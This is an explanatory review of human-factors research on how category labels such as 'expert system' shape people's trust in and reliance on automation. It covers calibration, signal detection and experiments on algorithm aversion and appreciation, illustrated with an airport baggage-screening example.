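# Trust in automation based on category membership: how labels such as "expert system" shape reliance in human-machine teams

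## Trust, reliance and when trust is appropriate

Trust in automation based on category membership is the trust people place in a machine because of the kind of machine they think it is. Someone who hears that a program is an "expert system", a new product or an AI expects a certain level of performance before seeing it work. The label can therefore lead people to rely on a poor system or ignore a good one. Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A human-machine team is a person and such a system working on the same task. The subject is part of human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people use machines.

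An airport baggage screener decides from X-ray images which bags to search by hand. If a supervisor introduces a detector that flags bags likely to contain a weapon and calls it an "expert system", the screener expects something of it before it has judged a single bag. Lee and See, whose account of trust underlies much of the field, call this route to trust analogical. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) studied a version of this case in the laboratory. According to *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), their participants screened luggage over 200 simulated trials with advice from a person or a machine, either an "expert" or a "novice".

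### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The question of trust hardly arises unless both conditions hold. For example, an airport screener using an automated weapons detector wants to keep weapons off the aircraft without holding up the queue. She cannot know whether the detector will be right about the next bag, and she is vulnerable because she will be held responsible if a knife gets through.

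Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying itself. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The screener believes that expert systems make few mistakes. This belief shapes her attitude, an evaluation with some feeling in it, and that attitude is trust. Trust inclines her to form an intention to search the bags that the detector flags and pass the rest. She then carries out this intention as far as circumstances allow, and this behaviour, acting on a system's output, is reliance.

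The distinction matters because factors other than trust also affect whether people rely on a system. A screener who has little trust in the detector may still follow it when the queue is long and she has no attention to spare for each image. For this reason, *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of how researchers study the subject, warns against inferring trust from reliance when workload is high. People also use systems they do not yet trust in order to find out how they behave. Conversely, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

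Reliance on automation depends on self-confidence as well as trust. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray studied operators of a simulated pasteurization plant and found that trust alone did not predict whether they chose automatic or manual control. The difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control predicted it better. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid with a consistent result. When the aid made errors, drivers' trust in it and use of it fell more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well as they did.

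In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that a system's errors affect people's use of it through trust only when the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the system involves some risk. An experiment with nothing at stake may therefore reveal little about trust, even if it records people's behaviour carefully.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and Moray divided the information that trust can be based on into performance, process and purpose, and Lee and See adopted the division. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far, its reliability and its ability at the task. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. Over time, the screener could learn the detector's performance by comparing its flags with what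 she finds in the bags. A training course might teach her that it matches shapes against a library of known weapons (process), or that its makers designed it for cabin bags, not freight (purpose).

People infer a sound process from good performance, and they infer from a stated purpose that a system will probably perform well. The label "expert system" invites such inferences when the screener has no record of the system's performance. Muir, an early theorist of trust in machines, expected trust to begin with predictability, which people observe, and to end in faith. But when she and Moray gave operators a written description of the automation's purpose, faith came early, and dependability and predictability followed. Lee and See conclude that trust has no fixed sequence of stages. It develops from whatever information is available, which for a new machine is often a statement of its purpose.

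Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of information, but it can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. Trust also suffers when the kinds of information conflict, as when a machine that its makers present as expert starts making basic mistakes.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is appropriate to the extent that it matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe this match in three ways. Trust is an attitude and has no natural unit, but an example can use the operator's expectancy instead, which is the percentage of correct answers she expects from the system.

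*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Suppose the detector classifies 70% of bags correctly, but the screener expects 95%. Over 200 bags, she expects 10 errors and the detector makes 60. This is overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its capability warrants. A colleague who expects only 50% trusts the detector too little, which Lee and See call distrust.

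*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose detectors at three checkpoints are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. A screener who expects 73%, 75% and 77% is correct on average, but her estimates span only 4 points when the real range is 30, so she trusts the worst machine almost as much as the best. Another who expects 70%, 85% and 100% has good resolution because she ranks and spaces the machines correctly, but poor calibration because she overrates each by 10 points. A category label is especially likely to reduce resolution, since every system with that label starts at the same level of trust.

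*Specificity* is the degree to which trust reflects differences between the parts of a system or changes in the system over time. If the detector is right about 95% of firearms and 60% of ceramic knives, but the screener expects 80% for both, her trust has low functional specificity. If the detector's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% when holiday travellers arrive with densely packed bags, a screener whose trust has high temporal specificity lowers her expectation within a few bags, while one whose trust has low temporal specificity keeps expecting the long-run average.

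Lee and Moray put this delay into mathematical form. They found that a first-order differential equation could account for the way trust changes after a fault, with the largest effect at once and a remainder that fades exponentially. In the simplest equation of this type, trust *T* moves towards capability *C* at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*)/*τ*

The time constant *τ* expresses temporal specificity. The smaller it is, the faster trust catches up with the detector's performance. If *τ* is 20 bags, a screener who expected 90% when the detector fell to 60% would still expect about 71% after 20 bags and between 61% and 62% after 60. Lee and Moray's own time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

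### Misuse and disuse

Overtrust and distrust are attitudes. Researchers describe the corresponding behaviours with two terms from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and distrust disuse, but attitudes affect behaviour only indirectly, so an overloaded operator can misuse a system that she distrusts.

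An error in trust does harm only when it changes a decision for the worse. In the theory of Dzindolet and colleagues, as Spain summarises it, operators compare how reliable they think the automation is with how reliable they think they are themselves. Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time on all bags, and a screener working alone is right on 60% of cluttered bags and 90% of simple ones. She will be right most often if she follows the detector on cluttered bags and her own judgment on simple ones. If she expects the detector to be right 95% of the time, she will follow it on every bag. This is still the right choice for cluttered bags, even though she overestimates the detector, but she will make 20 fewer correct decisions on every 100 simple bags than she would alone. An equally skilled colleague who expects the detector to be right only 50% of the time will never follow it, and will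 make 10 fewer correct decisions on every 100 cluttered bags than if he had. Relying on an imperfect aid can therefore be sensible, and a researcher who wants to identify misuse has to know how well the person would have done alone.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The 70% accuracy figure does not show which kinds of error the detector makes. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse judgements based on noisy evidence, distinguishes four outcomes for both the detector's output and the screener's decision.

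| | Answer: "weapon" | Answer: "no weapon" |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon in the bag | Hit | Miss |
| No weapon in the bag | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Suppose 50 of 100 test bags contain a weapon. One detector flags all 50 and 30 harmless bags, while another flags only 20 of the 50 and no harmless bags. Both are right about 70 bags, but a screener would have very different experiences with them.

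Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell bags containing weapons from harmless ones, from response bias, the readiness to answer "weapon" when in doubt. A common measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the proportion of weapons detected, *F* is the proportion of harmless bags flagged, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A screener with 93% hits and 31% false alarms and one with 69% hits and 7% false alarms both have a *d′* of about 2. They tell the bags apart equally well, but the first is quicker to call for a search. This distinction is useful in research on labels because an "expert" aid might make people answer "weapon" more often without improving their ability to tell weapons from harmless items.

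The response to a warning system likewise has two sides, which Meyer calls compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is responding as the system advises when it signals, here by searching a flagged bag. Reliance, in Meyer's sense, is refraining from action while the system gives no signal. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly to cover both. Chancey and Handley connect compliance with trust in signals, which is sensitive to false alarms, and reliance with trust in non-signals, which is sensitive to misses.

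A weapon detector's flags can deserve much less trust than its decisions not to flag. Suppose that 10 bags in 1,000 contain a weapon, and that the detector catches 90% of weapons and wrongly flags 10% of harmless bags. It will flag 108 bags, 9 of them correctly. It is right about 90% of all bags, but because weapons are rare, 11 flags in 12 are false. Only one of the 892 unflagged bags contains a weapon. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who set the alarm threshold without regard to how rare the condition is. A screener who hears "90% accurate" and applies the figure to each flag will expect most flags to be correct, and will soon find that most are false.

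### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Since trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists thirty measures, of which sixteen are self-reports, nine are behavioural and the rest physiological. The most common questionnaire with a cited source is a twelve-item checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), which has items for trust and for distrust. Later work found it less sensitive than other scales and biased towards positive answers. Researchers also dispute whether distrust is simply the opposite of trust. Spain reports, from an analysis with Bustamante and Bliss, that the two are related but distinct. Questions that researchers write for their own experiments are more common than any published scale, and often consist of a single item on how much the participant trusts the system. These are quick, but they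 make results hard to compare. Questionnaires also interrupt the task or, if given afterwards, depend on memory.

Behavioural measures avoid the interruption but can be hard to interpret. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss had 41 students search simulated radar images for a military target with advice from an imperfect aid. The aid never missed a target, so Spain and Bliss defined compliance as the number of trials on which a student reported one. This count includes targets that the student would have reported without help. Some researchers therefore record the person's own judgement first and count compliance only where the system disagrees with it. Others record how often people check the system's advice or take back control, and treat both as signs of distrust.

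Response times are harder to interpret. A quick decision to accept advice suggests trust, but so does a slow reaction to an event that the automation should have handled, because an operator who relies on the system is unprepared to step in. The evidence that slow reactions indicate trust is mixed.

In studies of how a label affects trust, the timing of the questionnaire matters. If a baggage screener fills it in before her first bag, her answers reflect what the label "expert system" led her to expect. By the end of the shift, her answers also reflect what she has seen the detector do.

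## How category membership produces trust

The screener has an attitude towards the detector before the first bag of the shift, although she has no record of its performance to base it on. Lee and See describe analytic, analogical and affective processes by which people turn what they know about a system into trust. Category membership works through the analogical process, but the other two influence how strong the resulting trust is and how long it lasts.

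### The analytic, analogical and affective processes

In analytic trust, a person reasons from evidence about how a system behaves. Rational-choice theorists treat this as an expected-value calculation, in which people estimate the probability of each outcome from past dealings and weigh gains against losses. The screener would reason this way if she counted how many flags led to a weapon, kept separate counts for half-empty and crowded bags, and weighed the trouble of a needless search against the harm of a missed knife. Lee and See accept the calculation as a standard for how much a person ought to trust, but they doubt that it describes how trust develops, because even expert decision makers seldom compare all their options consciously.

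The affective process works through emotion. People feel trust as well as think about it, and unease can alert them that a system is not behaving as they expected. Lee and See draw on gambling experiments by Bechara and colleagues, in which healthy participants showed a skin response before making risky choices and began to avoid those choices before they consciously recognised the risk. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did much worse at such tasks. In Lee and See's model, emotion influences analysis more than analysis influences emotion. Spain points out that someone who dislikes a system may therefore never use it enough to learn how good it is.

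In the analogical process, a person recognises a system as a member of a category and trusts it about as much as she trusts the category. Spain gives brand names and consumer reviews as examples of the information people use. Lee and See compare the process to what the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called rule-based behaviour, in which a person recognises a condition and applies the matching action. The screener's rule might be "if it is an expert system, follow it".

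### From cue to reliance

A cue first places the system in a category. The cue may be a name, brand, role or description, or the way the machine behaves. Miller (2002) proposed that computers have an etiquette, meaning the behaviour people find acceptable from a machine in a given role. Lee and See suggest that people may use etiquette to infer what kind of system they are dealing with and how it will perform. For example, a detector that displays "perhaps check this bag" might resemble a junior assistant, while one that displays "search this bag" might resemble a confident specialist, even if the two are equally accurate. Lee and See cite no experiment that tests whether people make such inferences.

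People then form expectations about the category, and these may differ between groups. Riley (1996) found that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. The students were also more confident in themselves, which would have reduced their reliance whatever they expected of the machine.

The expectancy sets how much a person trusts the system, and trust inclines her to rely on it as far as her workload and self-confidence allow. When a label has no effect on reliance in an experiment, the participants may have overlooked it, expected no more from an "expert" system than from any other, or trusted the system more but still preferred their own judgement. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they measure expectancy and trust as well as behaviour.

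Experience-based trust, which people base on a particular system's own successes and errors, differs from analogical trust in several ways.

| | Analogical trust | Experience-based trust |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | A cue and a familiar category | Many outputs from this system, with feedback on which were right |
| Mental effort | Low | High, if the person tracks performance across situations |
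| Speed | Available before first use | Grows with use |
| What makes it fail | A category that does not fit the system or the situation | Too few cases, missing feedback, or a change in the system or its surroundings |

Operators often see only part of a system's record. The screener discovers false alarms when she searches flagged bags and finds nothing, but she does not open the bags that the detector passes, so she rarely learns of a miss. Operators who run a pump by hand see even less, because they cannot observe how well the automatic controller would have run it. A label that discourages people from using the controller therefore also keeps them from finding out that the label was wrong. Lee and See expect small differences in initial trust to grow in this way, as one operator uses the automation and comes to trust it more while another stays with manual control and trusts it less.

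A weighted average shows how a category and a record could combine. Suppose the label leads the screener to expect a proportion *c* of correct answers, and she holds this expectation as firmly as if she had seen it borne out in *w* bags. After *n* real bags, of which the detector judged a proportion *r* correctly, her expectancy *E* would be

*E* = (*wc* + *nr*)/(*w* + *n*)

If *c* is 90%, *w* is 20 and the detector is right 70% of the time, she will expect 80% after 20 bags and about 72% after 200. If she holds the initial expectation more firmly, so that *w* is 200, she will still expect 80% after 200 bags. The formula is a standard for sensible learning and does not describe what operators do, but it shows that a label's effect depends on how high the expectation is and how firmly people hold it.

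### Roles, rules and swift trust

The idea that categories can support trust comes from research on organisations. Lee and See take much of it from Kramer's review *Trust and distrust in organizations* (1999). Kramer gives the example of engineers, whom people trust without having met them because of the education and regulation behind the role, whatever the individual's ability. Kramer, Brewer and Hanna (1996) describe trust based on presumptions about a person's category or role rather than on what the person has done.

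A machine's label can be weaker evidence than a person's role. An engineer has passed university and licensing examinations, and her profession can expel her. A supervisor or a sales department can call any program an "expert system" without comparable checks. A regulator's safety certificate would be closer to the engineer's licence, because someone has to test the machine first.

Formal rules can support trust in a similar way. Sitkin and Roth (1993) distinguish institutional trust, which depends on contracts, legal procedures and rules, from interpersonal trust, which depends on shared values. McKnight and colleagues (1998), who studied how trust begins between people with no shared history, describe such rules as safety nets. They also argue that a person's general readiness to trust matters most at the start of a relationship, when the situation is ambiguous.

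Researchers disagree about how fragile this early trust is. In *Why do users trust algorithms?*, a review of 72 articles, Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues (2022) cite McKnight and colleagues for the view that initial trust in technology is extremely fragile because it rests on a first experience or on what others say. Lee and See draw on the same work but claim only that trust is fragile when it has a single basis. If they are right, a screener who has only the supervisor's word for the detector should lose trust in it more easily than one who also knows how it works and who certified it.

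Temporary teams have no shared history. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996) called the trust that forms in them "swift trust". Members must act together before they can learn whether each colleague is reliable, so they start from what they know about one another's roles. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) applies the idea to emergency crews working with unfamiliar robots. It follows Haring and colleagues (2021), who list four components of swift trust in such teams: the environment, individual tendencies to trust, surface cues and "imported information". Imported information is what people bring with them, including stereotypes, certifications and group memberships. A firefighter who has never seen a particular robot may trust it because the fire service supplied it and the service's other equipment has worked.

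Findings about trust between people may not transfer fully to machines. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions of its own, although it reflects those of its designers, and that it does not respond to being trusted the way a colleague would. In an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000), participants could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust developed similarly and dropped quickly when performance declined, but it was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants thought the partner was a machine.

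Trust may also depend on the kind of machine. According to Cabiddu and colleagues, Glikson and Woolley (2020) found that trust in robots starts low and grows with experience, whereas trust in virtual agents such as chatbots starts high and falls when the agents turn out less intelligent than users expected. Both patterns are consistent with users starting from an expectation based on the category and revising it with experience. The starting levels may have changed since, because Glikson and Woolley wrote before today's language models came into general use.

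### Credentials as a shortcut

Organisational research describes what people infer from a role, but social psychology better explains when they stop at that inference and when they look further. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model distinguishes two ways of judging a message. Systematic processing means carefully examining all the available information. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule to an easily noticed cue, such as the communicator's credentials. People learn one such rule, "experts know best", because experts usually are right.

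People prefer the easier method as long as it leaves them confident enough. Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that effort depends on the gap between the confidence a person has and the confidence she wants. For a screener who wants to be moderately sure, the words "expert system" may close the gap. If she could lose her job for missing a weapon, she wants to be surer and should look harder at the image, provided that she has the time and skill. The model therefore predicts that labels will most influence people who are hurried, inexperienced or indifferent to the outcome.

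In an early test by Chaiken (1980), students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or disparaged undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a change such as a move to trimesters. Students who expected to later discuss the same issue responded to the number of arguments and ignored how likeable the administrator was. Those who expected to discuss a different issue did the opposite.

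Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model makes a similar distinction between a central route to persuasion, through the content of a message, and a peripheral route, through surface cues such as presumed expertise. Dijkstra (1999) used the model to explain why participants in his experiment followed wrong legal advice from an "expert" computer system. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that this model treats the two routes as mutually exclusive, whereas their own allows both kinds of processing to occur together. If careful thought displaces surface cues, giving operators time and a reason to concentrate should remove the effect of a label, but if both operate at once, the label may influence even a careful operator.

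Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) found evidence for the second possibility. They gave participants a description of a new telephone answering machine and attributed it either to *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or to a pamphlet from the retailer Kmart. The arguments in the description were strong, weak or mixed. Participants who believed their opinion hardly mattered relied on the source regardless of the arguments. Those who believed it mattered relied on the arguments when these were clearly strong or weak, though the source had an added effect when it agreed with them. When the arguments were mixed, the source influenced how these participants interpreted them, even though they read carefully.

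For the screener, the X-ray image takes the place of the arguments. When the outline of a knife is clear, she can check the detector's advice against the image, so the label should matter little. When the bag is cluttered, the evidence is ambiguous, and the label may change what she sees in it. Spain reports that an aid's expertise had more influence when radar images were poor. If a system gives advice without showing the data behind it, the operator can judge the advice only by its source, however motivated she is.

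Research on how people judge other people has similarly found that category-based judgement comes first and takes less effort, and that people turn to "individuating" information, the details of the particular person, mainly when those details do not fit the category. Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2007), in *Familiarity impacts person perception*, showed that mere familiarity can reduce attention to such details. They asked 144 students to judge a criminal suspect, after flashing a photograph of his face to some of them too briefly for conscious recognition. On a 9-point scale, students who had not seen his face rated his guilt at 5.58 when the evidence was mostly incriminating and 4.32 when it mostly cleared him. Those who had seen it gave ratings of 4.90 and 4.62, a difference that was not statistically reliable. In a second experiment, which described the suspect as a priest or a skinhead,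 familiarity with the evidence reduced attention to its content and tended to increase reliance on the category.

These experiments concerned people, and the exposure lasted a fraction of a second. But if the effect extends to machines, time spent near a system will not necessarily replace category-based trust with experience-based trust. A screener who has walked past the detector every day for a year may examine its errors less closely because the machine is familiar.

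### Observation, category and claims about performance

Lee and See's definition of the analogical process is ambiguous. Following Kramer, they write that the categories develop through direct observation of the trusted agent as well as through intermediaries and presumptions. Spain, by contrast, treats observing a system's performance as part of the analytic process and defines the analogical one by features such as expertise and credibility. They disagree because the distinction between sources of information overlaps with the distinction between ways a person uses it.

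| | Reasoning from evidence | Matching to a category |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own observations | She counts how many flags led to a weapon | After a week, she decides it is another "jumpy" machine like one she used before |
| Information from others | She works through a test report on its hits and false alarms | Her supervisor tells her that it is an "expert system" |

Most experiments on labels compare how much trust depends on an aid's description with how much depends on its observed performance. They describe the aid as "expert" or "novice", let participants watch it succeed and fail, and measure their trust. The results cannot show whether a participant who lost trust had estimated the error rate or had simply recategorized the aid as an unreliable machine. To separate these processes, researchers would need a measure of thinking, such as mental effort, or a second task that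 leaves participants no capacity to count the aid's errors. Dijkstra's experiment is a partial exception because he found that participants who relied on the "expert" system exerted less effort.

Labels can also overlap with claims about performance. Mayer (2008) had participants read a description of an automated warehouse system that presented its likely performance as high, standard or low. Merritt and Ilgen (2008) told one group that a luggage-screening aid was very accurate, predictable and dependable, and another that it was inaccurate, unpredictable and prone to breakdowns. A participant who expects more from the "very accurate" aid believes a statement about that particular machine and does not need to infer anything from its category.

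Gossip raises the same difficulty. Lee and See count it among the sources of analogical trust and cite Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995), who studied how people responded to warnings. Frequent false alarms slowed their responses, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. The gossip was about one system's error rate, so it gave people second-hand information about that system's record rather than its category.

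"Expert" can refer to a program's type or to its performance. In computing, an expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, so the term describes how it works. Someone who does not know this will probably take "expert" to mean "good at the task". The label can therefore be true and still mislead, since a program built from specialists' rules may be right only 70% of the time. When experiments contrast "expert" with "novice", the labels themselves imply a difference in performance. Labels that do not rank the systems, such as the name of a manufacturer or the type of technology, would better isolate the effect of category membership.

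### Why trust in a machine can begin with its purpose

Muir adopted her stages of trust, which run from predictability to faith, from a study of couples by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985). Zuboff (1988) observed a similar order among workers adapting to new technology, who began with trial and error, came to understand the machinery and finally had faith in it. In the experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), the operators who showed faith early had started with a written description of the automation.

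Lee and See attribute the difference to the information available at the start. Couples usually learn how each other behaves before they are sure of each other's intentions, and the workers Zuboff observed could learn by trying the technology. But a new machine often comes with a manual, a name and training that explain its purpose before users know how well it performs.

A stated purpose resembles a category label because people infer from it how well a system performs. Nass and Moon (2000) found that people judged the content on a "specialist" television set, such as one that showed only news, to be better than the content on a set that showed all kinds of programme. The term "weapon detector" might have a similar effect on the screener, although it describes the machine's job, not its accuracy. Swift trust in temporary teams also depends on such early inferences. So does trust in teams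 that work only online, where Coutu (1998) reported that all types of trust emerge at the beginning.

### The perfect automation schema

"Automation" is itself a category, and some people expect its members never to fail. Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe (2002) call this expectation the perfect automation schema. In psychology, a schema is a mental structure built from past experience that people use to interpret new cases. According to Spain, someone with this schema notices and remembers a machine's errors because they conflict with this expectation, then underestimates the machine's reliability and stops using it.

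In the weighted average above, a screener who expects 90% from a detector that achieves 70% lowers her expectation towards 70% and, on average, never falls below it. The perfect automation schema predicts that she will fall below 70%, into distrust, because each error counts for more than a success. An expectation of perfection is also easier to refute than one of high performance. A screener who expects 95% should see one miss in twenty bags, but that miss proves that the detector is not perfect. Spain extends the argument to "expert" aids, predicting that their errors will disappoint people more than those of "novices", and uses it to explain why trust in "expert" aids has broken down in experiments.

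Spain also suggests that people look for information that confirms their expectations, which would protect an "expert" aid from criticism. Chaiken and Maheswaran's result with mixed arguments could reconcile the two suggestions. A good label may lead people to interpret ambiguous evidence favourably, but it may also make an unmistakable error look worse. For example, a screener can excuse a detector for flagging a dense object that turns out to be a camera, but not for passing a bag with a pistol in plain view.

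To show that a sharp fall in trust after an error comes from the schema's beliefs about automation, researchers have to compare a machine with a human adviser who makes the same errors. Lee and See report that a machine's worst behaviour has a disproportionate effect on trust, but that negative experiences also outweigh positive ones between people. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids.

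### Where category-based trust should fail

Lee and See expect category-based trust to break down when people put a system in the wrong category or when conditions become abnormal. Their account of specificity also implies problems when a category is too broad or a system changes.

A cue may lead people to put a system in the wrong category. Webb and Hunt imagine a rescue worker who thinks of a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when it is running a simple loop of observing and reacting. The worker may expect it to look after her in an emergency that its designers never considered. A screener could make a similar mistake if she assumed that a detector with fixed rules could learn. She would keep expecting her corrections to improve it, even though they don't change its rules.

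A category can also be correct but too broad, because a label usually applies to a whole system, whose functions may differ in quality. Suppose the detector finds 95% of firearms and 60% of ceramic knives, and that nine weapons in ten are firearms and the rest are ceramic knives. It then finds 91.5% of all weapons. A screener who expects this figure has well-calibrated trust in the detector as a whole, but overestimates its performance on ceramic knives by more than 30 percentage points. Lee and See suggest that people need specific information about each part of a system before they can trust the parts to different degrees.

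Abnormal conditions remove the assurances on which a category depends. People rely on rules and roles to know what to expect in normal operation, but Lee and See argue that these can do harm when conditions are no longer normal. As evidence, they cite Malhotra and Murnighan (2002), who found that trust between people with a binding contract declined substantially once the contract was gone. When densely packed holiday bags reduce the detector's accuracy, the screener could trust it too much or too little. If she does not notice the change, she will keep expecting the accuracy she associates with the label "expert system". If she does notice, she may conclude that it was never an expert system and stop following it even for simple bags, on which it is still accurate.

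Finally, the system may change while its label stays the same. Poor maintenance can reduce a machine's performance, and a software update can suddenly raise or lower it. Cabiddu and colleagues point out that machine-learning systems can change their behavior as they learn, which makes them harder to predict over time. An old reputation can lead to distrust as easily as to overtrust. Screeners who dismissed a detector as useless may keep ignoring it after an update corrects its faults.

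Lee and See warn that laboratory results on analogical trust may not generalise to real workplaces, because such judgements grow out of procedures, dealings with other people and long experience. In a typical experiment, a researcher supplies the category in a few words and participants have about an hour to use it. These experiments could overstate the effect of labels, since Chaiken's model predicts that people with little at stake will rely on credentials. They could also understate it, because a screener whose colleagues, training and employer have told her for years that a certain make of detector is the best has much firmer expectations than a student who has just read the word "expert".

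## Experiments in which operators had only the label to go on

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers can give people the same advice under different names and never reveal whether it was right. A baggage screener, for example, might judge a few bags with a detector's help and never learn what was in them. If people follow the advice more under one name than under another, the difference must come from what they expect of a source with that name.

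### An "expert" system that was always wrong

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) studied how readily people accept a computer's mistakes. As Spain describes the experiment, participants chose a sentence in each of three law cases, using an attorney's notes and advice from an "expert" computer system. Participants did not know that the notes always contained the correct sentence and the system always recommended a wrong one.

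Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the system in all three cases and 35 disagreed at least once. Overall agreement was therefore between 51%, if those 35 disagreed every time, and 84%, if they each disagreed only once.

Participants who always agreed with the expert system reported less mental effort, scored lower on questions about what they had read, and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they "hardly studied the advice but just trusted the expert system", as the elaboration likelihood model would predict. But he grouped participants by their own answers. Those in a hurry might have skimmed the cases and accepted advice from any source. Disagreeing may also have taken effort itself, because it meant working out a different answer.

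Spain's more basic objection is that Dijkstra did not compare different levels of expertise. If just as many people had followed the same advice from a "novice" system, the word "expert" would have made no difference. It would also help to know how often people choose the wrong sentence without any advice. If each case had two equally plausible outcomes and participants ignored the system, one in eight, or about 9 of the 71, would still have agreed with it three times by chance. The actual figure of 36 is much higher, but the wrong answers may have been more tempting than this calculation assumes.

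Accounts also differ on whether participants noticed the errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, write that people still preferred the system after they saw it err. Dijkstra concluded that the participants who agreed with the advice had barely studied it, which fits Spain's account better. The disagreement matters because people who keep following a system after seeing it fail are relying on more than its label.

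### The same content under different names

An earlier experiment came closer to isolating the label. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, gave 84 people advice attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. When the arguments were the same, participants thought expert systems were more objective and rational than people. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as production rules ("if this, then that" statements), so the label and the format may have had a combined effect.

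This comparison was between an "expert system" and a human who was not described as an expert, so participants might have responded to "expert", to "system" or to both.

Nass and Moon describe a study in which participants watched the same news and entertainment segments on televisions with different labels. Some watched everything on one set labelled as a news and entertainment television. Others watched the news on a "news" television and the entertainment on an "entertainment" television. Although nothing suggested that one set was better than another, those with the specialist sets rated the news as higher in quality and more informative, and the entertainment as funnier.

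A television set does not produce what it shows, so its label gave viewers no good reason to think better of the programmes. The result suggests that even an irrelevant category can affect people's judgement. But the viewers rated programmes and had no decision to make, so the study did not measure reliance.

To separate the effect of "expert" from that of "machine", Madhavan's doctoral dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (2005), compared four advisers (an expert person, a novice person, an expert machine and a novice machine). In Study 1, participants rated the advisers from written descriptions, before working with any of them, and showed a bias towards automation. Madhavan and Wiegmann, who published the research in 2007, report that participants expected the machine to be more reliable than the person, whether both were described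 as novices or as experts. Participants also trusted the novice machine more than the novice person, but they trusted the expert person more than the expert machine.

The word "expert" increased trust in a person more than in a machine, possibly because people already assume machines are competent. Participants trusted the expert person more but expected the expert machine to be right more often, so trust and expectancy can differ. This makes sense if trust also depends on process and purpose. People may believe that a human expert will notice unusual circumstances or take responsibility for a mistake.

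Participants in Study 1 had no task and nothing at stake, so their ratings might not predict what they would do. In Madhavan's Study 2, participants worked with the advisers, and this time source and pedigree jointly influenced how reliable the advisers seemed.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than a person's, even when the algorithm performs better, and algorithm appreciation is the opposite. Some of the best-known evidence for aversion comes from people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes, but aversion also appears in experiments where people know only how the adviser is labeled.

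Explanations for algorithm aversion differ in whether the algorithm must first make a mistake. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025) lists several proposed explanations. One is the perfect automation schema, which would cause aversion only after an error. Others are the beliefs that algorithms cannot learn from experience, that they overlook unusual circumstances, or that they are dehumanizing. These beliefs could put people off before they see any advice.

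Label-only experiments have found both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues found appreciation in several estimation and forecasting tasks. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, gives their summary of the results, including that researchers they asked had predicted the opposite. Participants preferred algorithmic advice whether they saw both human and algorithmic advice or only one of them. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust.

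Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, studied assessments of risk, such as those used in banking and law enforcement. People thought less of an assessment when they believed that an algorithm had made it than when they believed a person had made the identical assessment. This need not contradict the finding that people consider expert systems more objective and rational, because someone can believe that a machine calculates consistently and still think it unfair to let one judge a defendant.

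Dijkstra and colleagues found a favourable view of expert systems in 1998, and *Credibility and Computing Technology*, an article from the same period, describes a general confidence in computers, which films and books often portrayed as infallible. Both sources count against the explanation that people once distrusted computers and have since grown used to them. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, also doubt this explanation, because recent studies still find both aversion and appreciation.

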